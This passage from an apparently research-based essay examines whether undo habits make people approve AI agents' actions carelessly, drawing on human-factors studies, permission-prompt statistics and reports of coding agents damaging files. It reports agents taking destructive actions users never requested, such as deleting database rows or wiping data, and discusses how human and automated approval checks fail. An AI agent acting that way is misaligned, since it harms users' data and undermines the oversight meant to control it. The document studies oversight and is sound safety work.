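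The pace of the work matters too. Observers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds on average to answer. Fleck and Mitroff note that baggage screeners typically spend three to five seconds on a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they doubt that hasty key presses explain many of the radiologists' misses. By the same reasoning, a chance to correct a hasty click might help more with an agent's routine permission prompts than with a long plan that the user has read and misunderstood.

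Forcing people to slow down is not a reliable alternative. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. One attempt made observers wait before answering, but this did not eliminate the problem. Another used an eye tracker to show observers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not make them search more thoroughly.

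O'Hara and Payne's delays had a different effect, perhaps because someone solving a puzzle can use the extra time to plan her next moves, while someone who thinks she has finished searching may just wait. So even if people spend longer on an approval when they have no undo, they may not catch more errors, and an experiment would have to measure both the time they spend and the errors they catch.

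### Taking risks in virtual reality

In *Just Undo It* (2024), Rasch, Perzl and colleagues studied undo in a task where mistakes were easy to see. They asked 32 people, in pairs, to build towers of blocks in virtual reality. Participants had four minutes to make a tower as tall as possible, sometimes with their partner and sometimes separately. They built towers without undo and with three versions of it. One reversed changes to a selected block, another reversed all of the participant's own changes, and the third reversed everything in the scene, including the partner's changes.

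Without undo, one participant wrote that mistakes were "devastating", and participants said they acted more thoughtfully, which some liked and others didn't. After using the version that reversed their own changes, one participant reported having the "confidence to take risks", and another was no longer afraid of making mistakes. Rasch and colleagues concluded that undo encouraged people to take more risks when building.

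These comments fit the idea that people take less care when they have undo, but they are weak evidence of how people behaved. The questionnaire had no question about risk, and the researchers did not measure how precariously people stacked the blocks. Towers were not significantly taller with any version of undo than without it, so it is hard to tell whether the risks helped people build higher.

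Undo made the task feel easier only when it could reverse changes to many blocks. On a 100-point scale of how demanding the task was, people gave an average rating of 40 without undo and about 34 or 35 with the two versions that could do this. With the version for single blocks, the average was 42. When a tower collapsed, restoring it one block at a time took about as much effort as building a new tower. An undo command that does little to fix a particular mistake may therefore give people little reason to be less careful.

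### From puzzles to approvals

The main evidence that people check less while undo is available is O'Hara and Payne's experiment with the undo command. The studies of reversible decisions and the comments from virtual reality are consistent with it. But nobody in these experiments was approving an agent's actions, and approval differs from solving a puzzle in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

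Undo can save someone solving a puzzle a lot of effort, because she can try moves instead of planning them. Someone approving an agent's proposal has less effort to save, since the agent has already come up with the action. If she already clicks "Allow" after a glance, undo can hardly make her less careful. But she may feel safe checking less because the agent is usually right and she can roll back its mistakes. Undo could then reduce her checking more than it would if she were doing the work herself.

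Visual search is more like approval in that both involve a long series of quick yes-or-no decisions, with only a few bad items. The evidence for reduced care is also weakest in visual search, since the chance to correct an answer didn't measurably affect the accuracy of the first one. Easy undo plausibly makes people plan less, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes them approve more of an agent's errors.

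The puzzle experiments also give some reason to doubt that the habit would do much harm. When O'Hara and Payne made undo harder to use, people planned more. People who adjust this readily would probably also slow down when an agent proposes an action that nobody can undo. But the added difficulty was easy to notice in the puzzle, and the people solving it had not spent years using a version with easy undo.

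## Does the habit carry over to actions that cannot be undone?

No known study has trained people to work with undo and then tested them without it, so there is no direct evidence for or against this link in the hypothesis. There is some indirect evidence. In one experiment, people who had learned a careful way of copying a pattern kept using part of it after they no longer needed it. In another, people who had clicked through a series of harmless messages were more likely to click through a security warning that looked similar. But people seem to drop a careless habit quickly once it has bad effects they notice, and losing undo may have no noticeable effect until they make a serious mistake.

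### How undo can lead to permanent mistakes

In their 1996 paper on undo and risk, Dix and colleagues argued that undo can cause errors that would never have happened without it. The argument has three steps:

1. Undo encourages people to explore, trying things that they may have to take back.
2. People who explore in this way make more mistakes.
3. Undo sometimes fails, and some of the extra mistakes then become permanent.

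Later experiments support the idea that people use undo to explore. In *Undoing in human planning*, Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022) asked people to connect as many dots as possible on a map within a limit on total line length. On some trials, people could undo as many moves as they liked. They undid moves more often after errors than after correct moves, and they tended to pause for a long time before a run of undos. Kim and colleagues concluded that people were both correcting errors and exploring other routes.

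*Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* describes a similar task, in which people connected cities using a limited budget for roads. Those who could undo their decisions planned less thoroughly at first, but improved their routes by reversing decisions and got better results.

For the third step, Dix and colleagues used the example of Microsoft Word 5.1, which could undo only the last change to a document. Scrolling and switching from the normal view to the page layout view didn't count as changes, so a user who accidentally deleted a paragraph and then switched to page layout could still get it back. But if she switched to outline mode instead, Word greyed out the undo command. She could then no longer use it to recover the paragraph, and she would have had no warning that changing the view would do this.

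In their 1992 experiments with Word 5.1, Wright, Monk and Harrison found that users could not always predict what undo would do, even during ordinary editing. The program treated some groups of actions, such as a short burst of typing, as a single action, and users struggled to predict where a group began and ended. They still found undo useful, perhaps because the grouping usually matched their own idea of the last thing they had done. People have little reason to learn the limits of an undo command that nearly always does what they expect.

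Switching programs can cause similar confusion. Mancini and colleagues note that a second undo goes one step further back in some programs but cancels the first in others.

Word 6 fixed the problem with outline mode and let users undo up to 100 commands, but Dix and colleagues found a new way for users to lose work. A user who scrolls too far down the undo menu can end up with a blank page. She can still redo everything, but if she accidentally presses the space bar first, Word treats the space as a new edit and clears the redo list, so she could lose her last 100 commands with one keystroke. Dix and colleagues suggested asking for confirmation after a large undo, although Jef Raskin thought people learn to dismiss such confirmation boxes.

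These examples show how undo can lead to permanent mistakes, but they don't show that the habit carries over, because the user who switches to outline mode doesn't know that undo will stop working.

The difference between a mistaken belief and a habit also matters for payments. Suppose a man whose bank has refunded disputed card payments sends bitcoin to the wrong address, and no bank can reverse the transfer. If he thought a bank could, he was misinformed. If he knew the transfer was final but didn't check the address, just as he usually doesn't check the details when he pays by card, his habit may have carried over. A survey of people's beliefs about payments could show how many are misinformed, but not how carefully they act when they know the facts.

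### What happens when undo disappears

An example with invented numbers helps separate the effect of having undo from the effect of losing it. Suppose careful users make 10 mistakes in every 1,000 actions, users who have relaxed because they have undo make 50, and undo works 99% of the time when it is available.

| Users | Undo | Mistakes per 1,000 actions | Permanent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
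| Careful | None | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 99% reliable | 10 | 0.1 |
| Relaxed | 99% reliable | 50 | 0.5 |
| Relaxed | None | 50 | 50 |

The relaxed users with undo make five times as many mistakes as the careful users without it, but only a twentieth as many permanent ones. They would do worse only if undo failed more than 20% of the time. Dix and colleagues concede that undo that works 99% of the time may be no worse overall than no undo. Their narrower claim also holds in this example, because the relaxed users make 0.4 more permanent mistakes than they would if they had stayed careful with undo available.

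The serious harm comes when the relaxed users move to a setting without undo and keep working the same way. They then make 50 permanent mistakes, five times as many as careful users would.

People who supervise agents usually face reversible and irreversible actions in the same session. Suppose a user supervises 1,000 actions, of which 990 are edits that undo can always reverse and ten are irreversible. The irreversible share, 1%, is close to Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. If she is relaxed about all 1,000 actions, she can expect 0.5 irreversible mistakes. If she is careful with the ten irreversible ones, she can expect 0.1. In this example, carry-over causes one extra irreversible mistake in every 2,500 actions.

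An irreversible mistake can do far more harm than a bad edit. Without undo, a careful user would permanently spoil about ten of the 990 edits. Undo saves her from this, but if her relaxed habits carry over completely, she makes 0.4 extra irreversible mistakes. So, leaving aside the time she saves by checking less, she would be worse off with undo only if an irreversible mistake did more than about 25 times as much harm as a spoiled edit. Sending everyone's salaries to the wrong address could easily do that much harm. Even then, she would do best to keep undo and slow down for the ten actions it can't reverse.

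### Habits that outlast their reasons

These calculations assume that people stay relaxed when they shouldn't. *The influence of training and experience on memory strategy* (Patrick, Morgan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people keep a way of working after conditions change, but its experiments did not involve undo.

Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks, which they could see only while the mouse cursor was over it. During 30 training rounds, one group had to wait 2.5 seconds for the pattern to appear each time they looked, which encouraged them to memorise more of it per look. Another group trained without the delay. Both groups then did ten rounds with no delay.

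The Psychonomic Society's *The transcendental mind* reports how many blocks people placed correctly after their first look at the pattern, which indicates how much they had memorised:

| Group | During training | Afterwards, with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the delay | 3.45 | 2.86 |
| Trained without the delay | 2.15 | 2.14 |

The gap between the groups shrank from 1.30 blocks to 0.72 once the delay was gone, which is still a little over half of the original gap. This is good evidence that people can keep working in a certain way after the conditions that made it sensible have changed.

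In this case, though, people carried a demanding habit into an easier setting, and it did them no harm, since the two groups made similar numbers of errors. Someone who loses undo faces the opposite change, from a setting where she can safely be relaxed to one where she has to be careful.

Patrick and colleagues also trained people under easier conditions than they later faced, and found that the earlier habit did not necessarily carry over. In another of their experiments, people began to memorise more after just two delayed looks in a row. O'Hara and Payne's puzzle solvers likewise planned more when undo took more effort. These results are the best evidence against harmful carry-over, because they suggest that people used to easy conditions can become more careful almost at once.

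But people felt the delay every time they looked at the pattern, whereas clicking "Allow" takes no longer when an action cannot be undone. A user who hasn't read the action's details may not notice the difference until something goes wrong.

### How soon people would learn from mistakes

Someone who moves to a program with no undo would probably find out quickly that mistakes are permanent. In the example above, relaxed users make a mistake in one action out of 20. If a user becomes careful after three permanent mistakes, that would take about 60 actions on average, and she would make about nine more mistakes in the remaining 940. Her total would be about 12, close to the careful users' ten and far below the 50 she would make if she never learned. She can only learn this way if she notices her mistakes soon after making them.

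An agent's user would learn much more slowly. If one action in 100 is irreversible and she gets 5% of those wrong, she makes an irreversible mistake once in 2,000 actions, or once in 20 working days at 100 approvals a day. Between mistakes, she approves about 20 irreversible actions without trouble, so she could easily conclude that she is being careful enough.

She may also never hear about the mistake. For example, if the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, the stranger may not reply. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, describes how people respond to hidden risks of this kind. Using a phone may seem harmless at the time, but the traces it leaves can do harm much later if somebody inspects the device.

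Some of the defectors relaxed after learning specific facts about the threat, and they also took more precise precautions. Others relaxed because nothing bad had happened for a long time, though they understood the threat no better. Lessons from earlier persecution seemed to keep some of them vigilant. The defectors faced far greater dangers than office workers do, and their behaviour had nothing to do with undo. But the study suggests that people can treat a long period without visible harm as a sign of safety even when it is weak evidence.

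People's sense of how well they are doing may not correct this. Rasch and colleagues found that people who built towers in virtual reality felt more successful with more powerful kinds of undo, although they did not consistently perform better. The researchers attributed the positive response partly to people's familiarity with undo on ordinary computers. If people also overestimate how much undo protects them when they work with agents, they may blame a bad result on chance and carry on as before.

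### When clicking becomes a habit

People might also carry over the habit of clicking, whatever they believe about undo. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who get used to routine notifications pay less attention to a security warning they have not seen before.

Six hundred people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and animated versions. They had ten seconds for each picture and believed that wrong answers would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. A simulated message from the Firefox browser appeared in place of the score after the first picture for some participants, before they had seen any score boxes, and after 14 score boxes for others.

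About 60 people saw each of the four browser messages at each point. The table shows roughly what share clicked through, calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report. The first two messages looked more like the score box than the other two did.

| Browser message | Clicked through with no earlier boxes | Clicked through after 14 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share your location | 25% | 46% |
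| Install a browser extension | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros (small programs) | 13% | 8% |

The clearest change was for the location request, the message that looked most like the score box. The odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high after the 14 boxes. The odds for the extension request nearly doubled, but this result is less certain because its confidence interval (0.89 to 4.24) includes 1, which would mean no change.

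To check whether people had clicked through because they were tired or in a hurry by the end, Vance and colleagues showed another 120 people a picture of a yellow duck in place of a browser message. Those who saw it after 14 score boxes responded no faster than those who saw it at the start, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

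The study is less convincing about the role of appearance. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, and people may be warier of saving a program than of sharing their location. Only about two people in each group clicked through the message about saving a program, too few to show whether the score boxes had any effect.

The response times also suggest that the habit may have spread more widely. The estimated time for the location request fell from about 4.2 seconds at the start to 3.1 seconds after the 14 boxes. For the message about saving a program, it fell from about 4.5 seconds to 4.0. Vance and colleagues treat the second change as no different from zero, but they report a p-value of 0.021, below the usual threshold of 0.05. So people may have read even a dissimilar message a little less carefully.

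The experiment packed many notifications into about five minutes. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment on the same question. It again found that habituation spreads from notifications to warnings, and that it spreads less when warnings look different or require a different kind of response. The paper argues that this can happen even when people know the difference between a warning and a routine notification, because habituation is not a conscious process. If so, the shop owner could know that she can't take back an email and still click "Allow" without reading it.

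People may keep the habit when the stakes change if the message stays the same. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sunshine and colleagues in which people correctly judged the risk when they saw a browser's security warning on a library website, then wrongly judged it to be the same when the warning appeared on a banking website. An agent that uses the same box for editing a draft and for sending it could lead users to make a similar mistake.

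*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that people's brains respond less to a security warning from the second viewing on, but that their attention recovers after a period without it. Vance and colleagues agree that habituation is usually short-lived, but they add that people can also learn to process a familiar sight more efficiently, and that this learning can last much longer. Someone who uses an agent occasionally may therefore return to its prompts with fresh attention, while someone who approves actions all day has little chance to recover.

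These experiments show that a habit of clicking can spread, but the participants were not relying on undo. They clicked through the score boxes because the boxes were harmless and clicking was the only way to continue.

Undo might still strengthen the habit, because it removes many of the consequences of a careless approval. A user who loses an hour's work after approving a bad edit might read the next prompt more closely, but she has little reason to if she can restore the file in a few seconds. This is conjecture, but it would explain how undo could make people less careful with irreversible actions even if they never consciously relied on it.

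## How closely do people check what agents do?

People often don't check agents' actions very closely. In the largest test so far, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command while working with a coding agent, and 86% approved it. Surveys and usage records also suggest many people let agents' actions through with little scrutiny. But none of this evidence shows that undo habits are the cause. People might also check too little because they see too many approval prompts, because the agent is usually right, or because the prompts don't show what an action will do.

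### How supervising differs from acting

When the shop owner writes an email herself, she chooses the recipient and the refund, so she has thought about both at least once. When an agent writes it, she has to work out what could be wrong with a finished proposal, possibly after seeing dozens that were fine.

Airline pilots face a similar problem when they monitor an autopilot. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains that catching rare and unpredictable failures requires constant attention, which people can't keep up for hours. People who operate very reliable systems also tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

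Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on two related problems in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is a tendency to accept the system's output as correct instead of looking for other information. Suppose an agent proposes sending an invoice and says it has verified the address. If the shop owner doesn't look at the address because the agent is usually right, she may be complacent. If she notices the address looks odd but accepts the agent's assurance, she shows automation bias. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Parasuraman and Manzey saw a lack of attention as central to both.

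People can check an agent's work very little without being complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions that most definitions of complacency share: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less than she should, and this leads to failures. By this definition, a user who skims a reliable agent's edits may not be complacent if those edits are easy to undo.

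Supervising an automated system can still make errors harder to catch. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. But even with an unreliable system, they caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

People can also be warier of an agent's actions than of their own. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or default settings that benefit the seller. Supervision helped people avoid these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, mainly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. However, they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Such a supervisor might stop an odd payment but overlook a subscription box the agent had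 left ticked.

### Hidden defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers catch a coding agent's mistakes and whether seeing the agent fail makes them more careful. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand in. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

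The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it visibly failed automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

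Seeing the agent fail made participants check its work more closely only briefly, if at all. They fixed about 39% of silent defects when they had not yet seen a visible failure in that round of tasks, and 40% when they had. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The one-in-11 result comes from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

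Feedback on their own mistakes may have helped people more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had really worked. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice.

None of the tasks involved an irreversible action. But if seeing a failure makes people careful only for the next task or so, the shop owner who sees a bad edit in the morning will no longer be extra careful by the afternoon, when the agent is about to send a bad email.

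### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Most of an agent's proposals are harmless, and people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, in which people could correct their answers, suggested that they also sometimes answer "no" by habit even when they have seen the target.

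People who approve an agent's actions habitually say yes. To test this in practice, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

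The drop from 17% to 5% suggests that people become less careful as they answer more prompts. It might also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The number of prompts in a session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they already approved about 83% of them near the start. Some may have developed the habit in earlier work with agents.

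The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so the experiment probably overstates how often people would approve such a command on a real project. Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default for many customers, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human review.

Data from real use point the same way, but less clearly. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. An AI model also graded how severe the harm was. Still, these cases show that people sometimes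 let serious mistakes through when the consequences are real.

### What usage records show

Many users tell the agent not to ask for approval. Experienced Claude Code users do this about twice as often as new ones. The difference may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start and taken a while to change the setting.

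More recent figures suggest that users have removed a large share of the prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

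Reviews of finished code show a similar change over time. Coding agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, across 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

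Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely. This argument is weak because justified trust should also lead to less inspection, since checking a more reliable agent is less worthwhile. Reviewers would also write fewer comments if the code had fewer faults, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

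Undo doesn't explain the trend well either. Developers could use Git to reverse accepted changes throughout the study, so undo could explain why reviewers took little care, but not why they took less over time, unless they came to rely on it more.

### What people say they do

Surveys can reach people whose records researchers never see, though people may not describe their own habits accurately. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others recruited through industry contacts and online communities. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered questions about how they handle them.

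About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. They could choose more than one answer, so someone who skims most requests but reads the unfamiliar ones may be counted in both groups. A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which found overconfidence among programmers, is a reason to doubt the 70% figure.

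About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. One interviewee relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable but was still especially cautious about deletions, asking the agent for its reasons and preferring to delete things manually. By this person's own account, then, relying on undo need not make someone careless about actions that are hard to reverse.

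Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. This resembles undo dependence because people rely on a safeguard outside the prompt instead of reading the prompt. Relying on a sandbox is reasonable as long as it contains the harm, but a sandbox that allows internet access may not stop an agent from sending out a password.

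Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% often did so. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%), with destructive commands in between.

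Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This measure is broad, since it includes developers who were lax about only one of the seven types. But the result suggests that developers who read the code don't always read the commands. This matters because a command can leak a password or delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

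Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers check more closely. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical or medical harm also said they approved six of the seven types less carefully. These are correlations in a sample of volunteers, so they don't show that knowledge makes people careless. Perhaps people who know more about agents are more willing to admit how they use them.

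### When people without a software background approve actions

Office workers and shoppers may behave differently from programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

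Participants allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested actions (40%), compared with 94% of the actions the task required, so they weren't approving everything blindly. Some of the unrequested actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed.

The assistant also proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and 12 of the 34 people allowed it. The same number allowed each of three other requests, which were to read their recent bank transactions, read their private messages and add $12 of travel insurance. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. So the word "permanently" didn't make the deletion stand out from the other requests. But this was only one deletion, and people may have thought an old timesheet wasn't worth keeping. To show how much permanence mattered, Yan would have had to offer the same deletion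 with and without a way to restore the file.

### What happened when agents damaged files

Reports of real damage show where oversight broke down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software problems. Across the full set, 158 reports described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

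Inadequate user review was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the user saw an approval prompt that didn't make the effects clear. At least six reports involved both. The AI model was a cause in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so inadequate review was often only one of several causes.

One example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run a file called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions, and the user can't tell which without opening it. In another example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that kind of command. A user who chose this option for one harmless edit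 would get no warning about later commands like it.

In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the damage was, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. These figures probably overstate how often the damage is serious, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. Auto-approval was involved in 80 of the 290 cases, but this doesn't show that it causes 28% of accidents or that it is more dangerous than manual approval. Comparing the two would require data on how often people use each setting and how often nothing goes wrong.

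### Why acceptance rates reveal so little

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's newer figure, mentioned earlier, is 97%. These figures don't prove that people approve prompts without checking, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they check less than before.

An acceptance rate mostly reflects how many proposals are harmless, so it is a poor measure of whether users catch the dangerous ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and two users each refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they prefer a different approach. If the first user refuses every dangerous action and the second approves every one, their acceptance rates are 96.9% and 97.0%.

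The remaining prompts are also a biased sample. A user who clicks "don't ask again" removes some prompts she would have accepted, which lowers her acceptance rate even if she is no more careful than before. If impatient users switch prompts off, the figures cover only people still willing to answer them. If agents improve, people should accept more of their proposals. A rise from 93% to 97% could therefore come from a change in who answers the prompts or from better agents.

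Multiplying the acceptance rate by the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible would not show how many irreversible actions people approve. The acceptance rate covers prompts that Claude Code showed to its users, while the 0.8% covers calls through Anthropic's public interface, many of which no person approved individually. People may also accept irreversible actions more or less often than other actions.

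Planting a known error is more informative because it shows whether people catch the proposals they should refuse. Researchers also need to count how many harmless proposals people refuse, since someone who refuses everything will catch every error.

### Four explanations

The evidence so far suggests four reasons people might check an agent's actions too little. All four can be true at once, but each would call for a different remedy.

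**Fatigue.** People get tired of answering prompts or stop noticing them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees called approving each request "exhausting", and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. The testers also refused a smaller share of requests late in their sessions, which fits this explanation. If fatigue is the problem, people should catch more errors after a break or when they see fewer prompts, even if nothing else changes.

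**Justified trust.** An agent that is nearly always right doesn't need much checking. One person interviewed for Dissanayake and colleagues' study described examining an AI system's work at first, then handing tasks over once it was clearly doing well. If people's trust is justified, they should check more when the agent makes more mistakes or when a mistake would do more harm. Respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they did this, but the developers of safety-critical systems in Wu and colleagues' survey reported the opposite.

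People may read a prompt carefully and still not understand what they are approving, because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Users are more willing to reject plans, which describe an approach in ordinary language, and this fits the explanation. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

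An experiment provides better evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposals each. Half of the proposals broke the user's instructions, sometimes in a way that only an earlier step revealed. In one case, the user had asked an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent proposed sending the auditor a file. The file's name and recipient looked fine, but the agent had earlier copied the raw invoices into the file.

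Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

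People approved fewer than half as many forbidden proposals with the fullest prompt as with the simplest. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but this difference could be due to chance. Seeing the original instructions may also have reminded people what to look for.

Missing information is therefore part of the explanation, but people still approved about a quarter of the forbidden proposals when they had every relevant fact. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous as written, so better prompts won't help much if people don't read them.

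**Reliance on undo.** People may let an action through because they expect they can reverse it. This explanation has the least direct support of the four, because none of these studies recorded whether people thought they could undo each action and compared that with how carefully they checked it. The interviewee who relied on backups and Git shows that some people think about recovery, but that person was also cautious about deletions.

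Removing undo while keeping the agent, the number of prompts and the information in them the same would help distinguish this explanation from the others. The table shows what should help under each explanation and why the result could still be misleading.

| Explanation | What should help people catch more errors | Why the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | A break, or fewer prompts | With fewer prompts, people may assume that each one matters more |
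| Justified trust | Seeing the agent make more mistakes, or higher stakes | Removing undo also raises the stakes |
| Missing information | A clear statement of what the action will do | The statement may also act as a warning |
| Reliance on undo | Removing undo and telling people so | A sensible person with no undo habit would also check more |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because someone who checks more closely after losing undo has adjusted well. Harmful carry-over would show up only if they kept checking lightly even though they knew the next action was permanent and a mistake would be serious.

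## Do people want more control when an agent's action is irreversible?

People say they want more control when an agent's action is irreversible. In a small study of students using an agent, the students wanted to be asked first far more for sending an email than for any other task. It is less clear whether this wish leads people to catch mistakes. When researchers gave people a better view of an agent's work or a larger part in it, people did not reliably spot more errors.

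### What students wanted to approve

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They worked with invented documents and a test email account.

In one task, OpenClaw drafted and sent an email asking a professor for clarification. In the others, it searched a folder for a tuition deadline, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and worked out which version of an assignment the student should submit. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the averages.

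| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first | Wanting to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Participants wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule.

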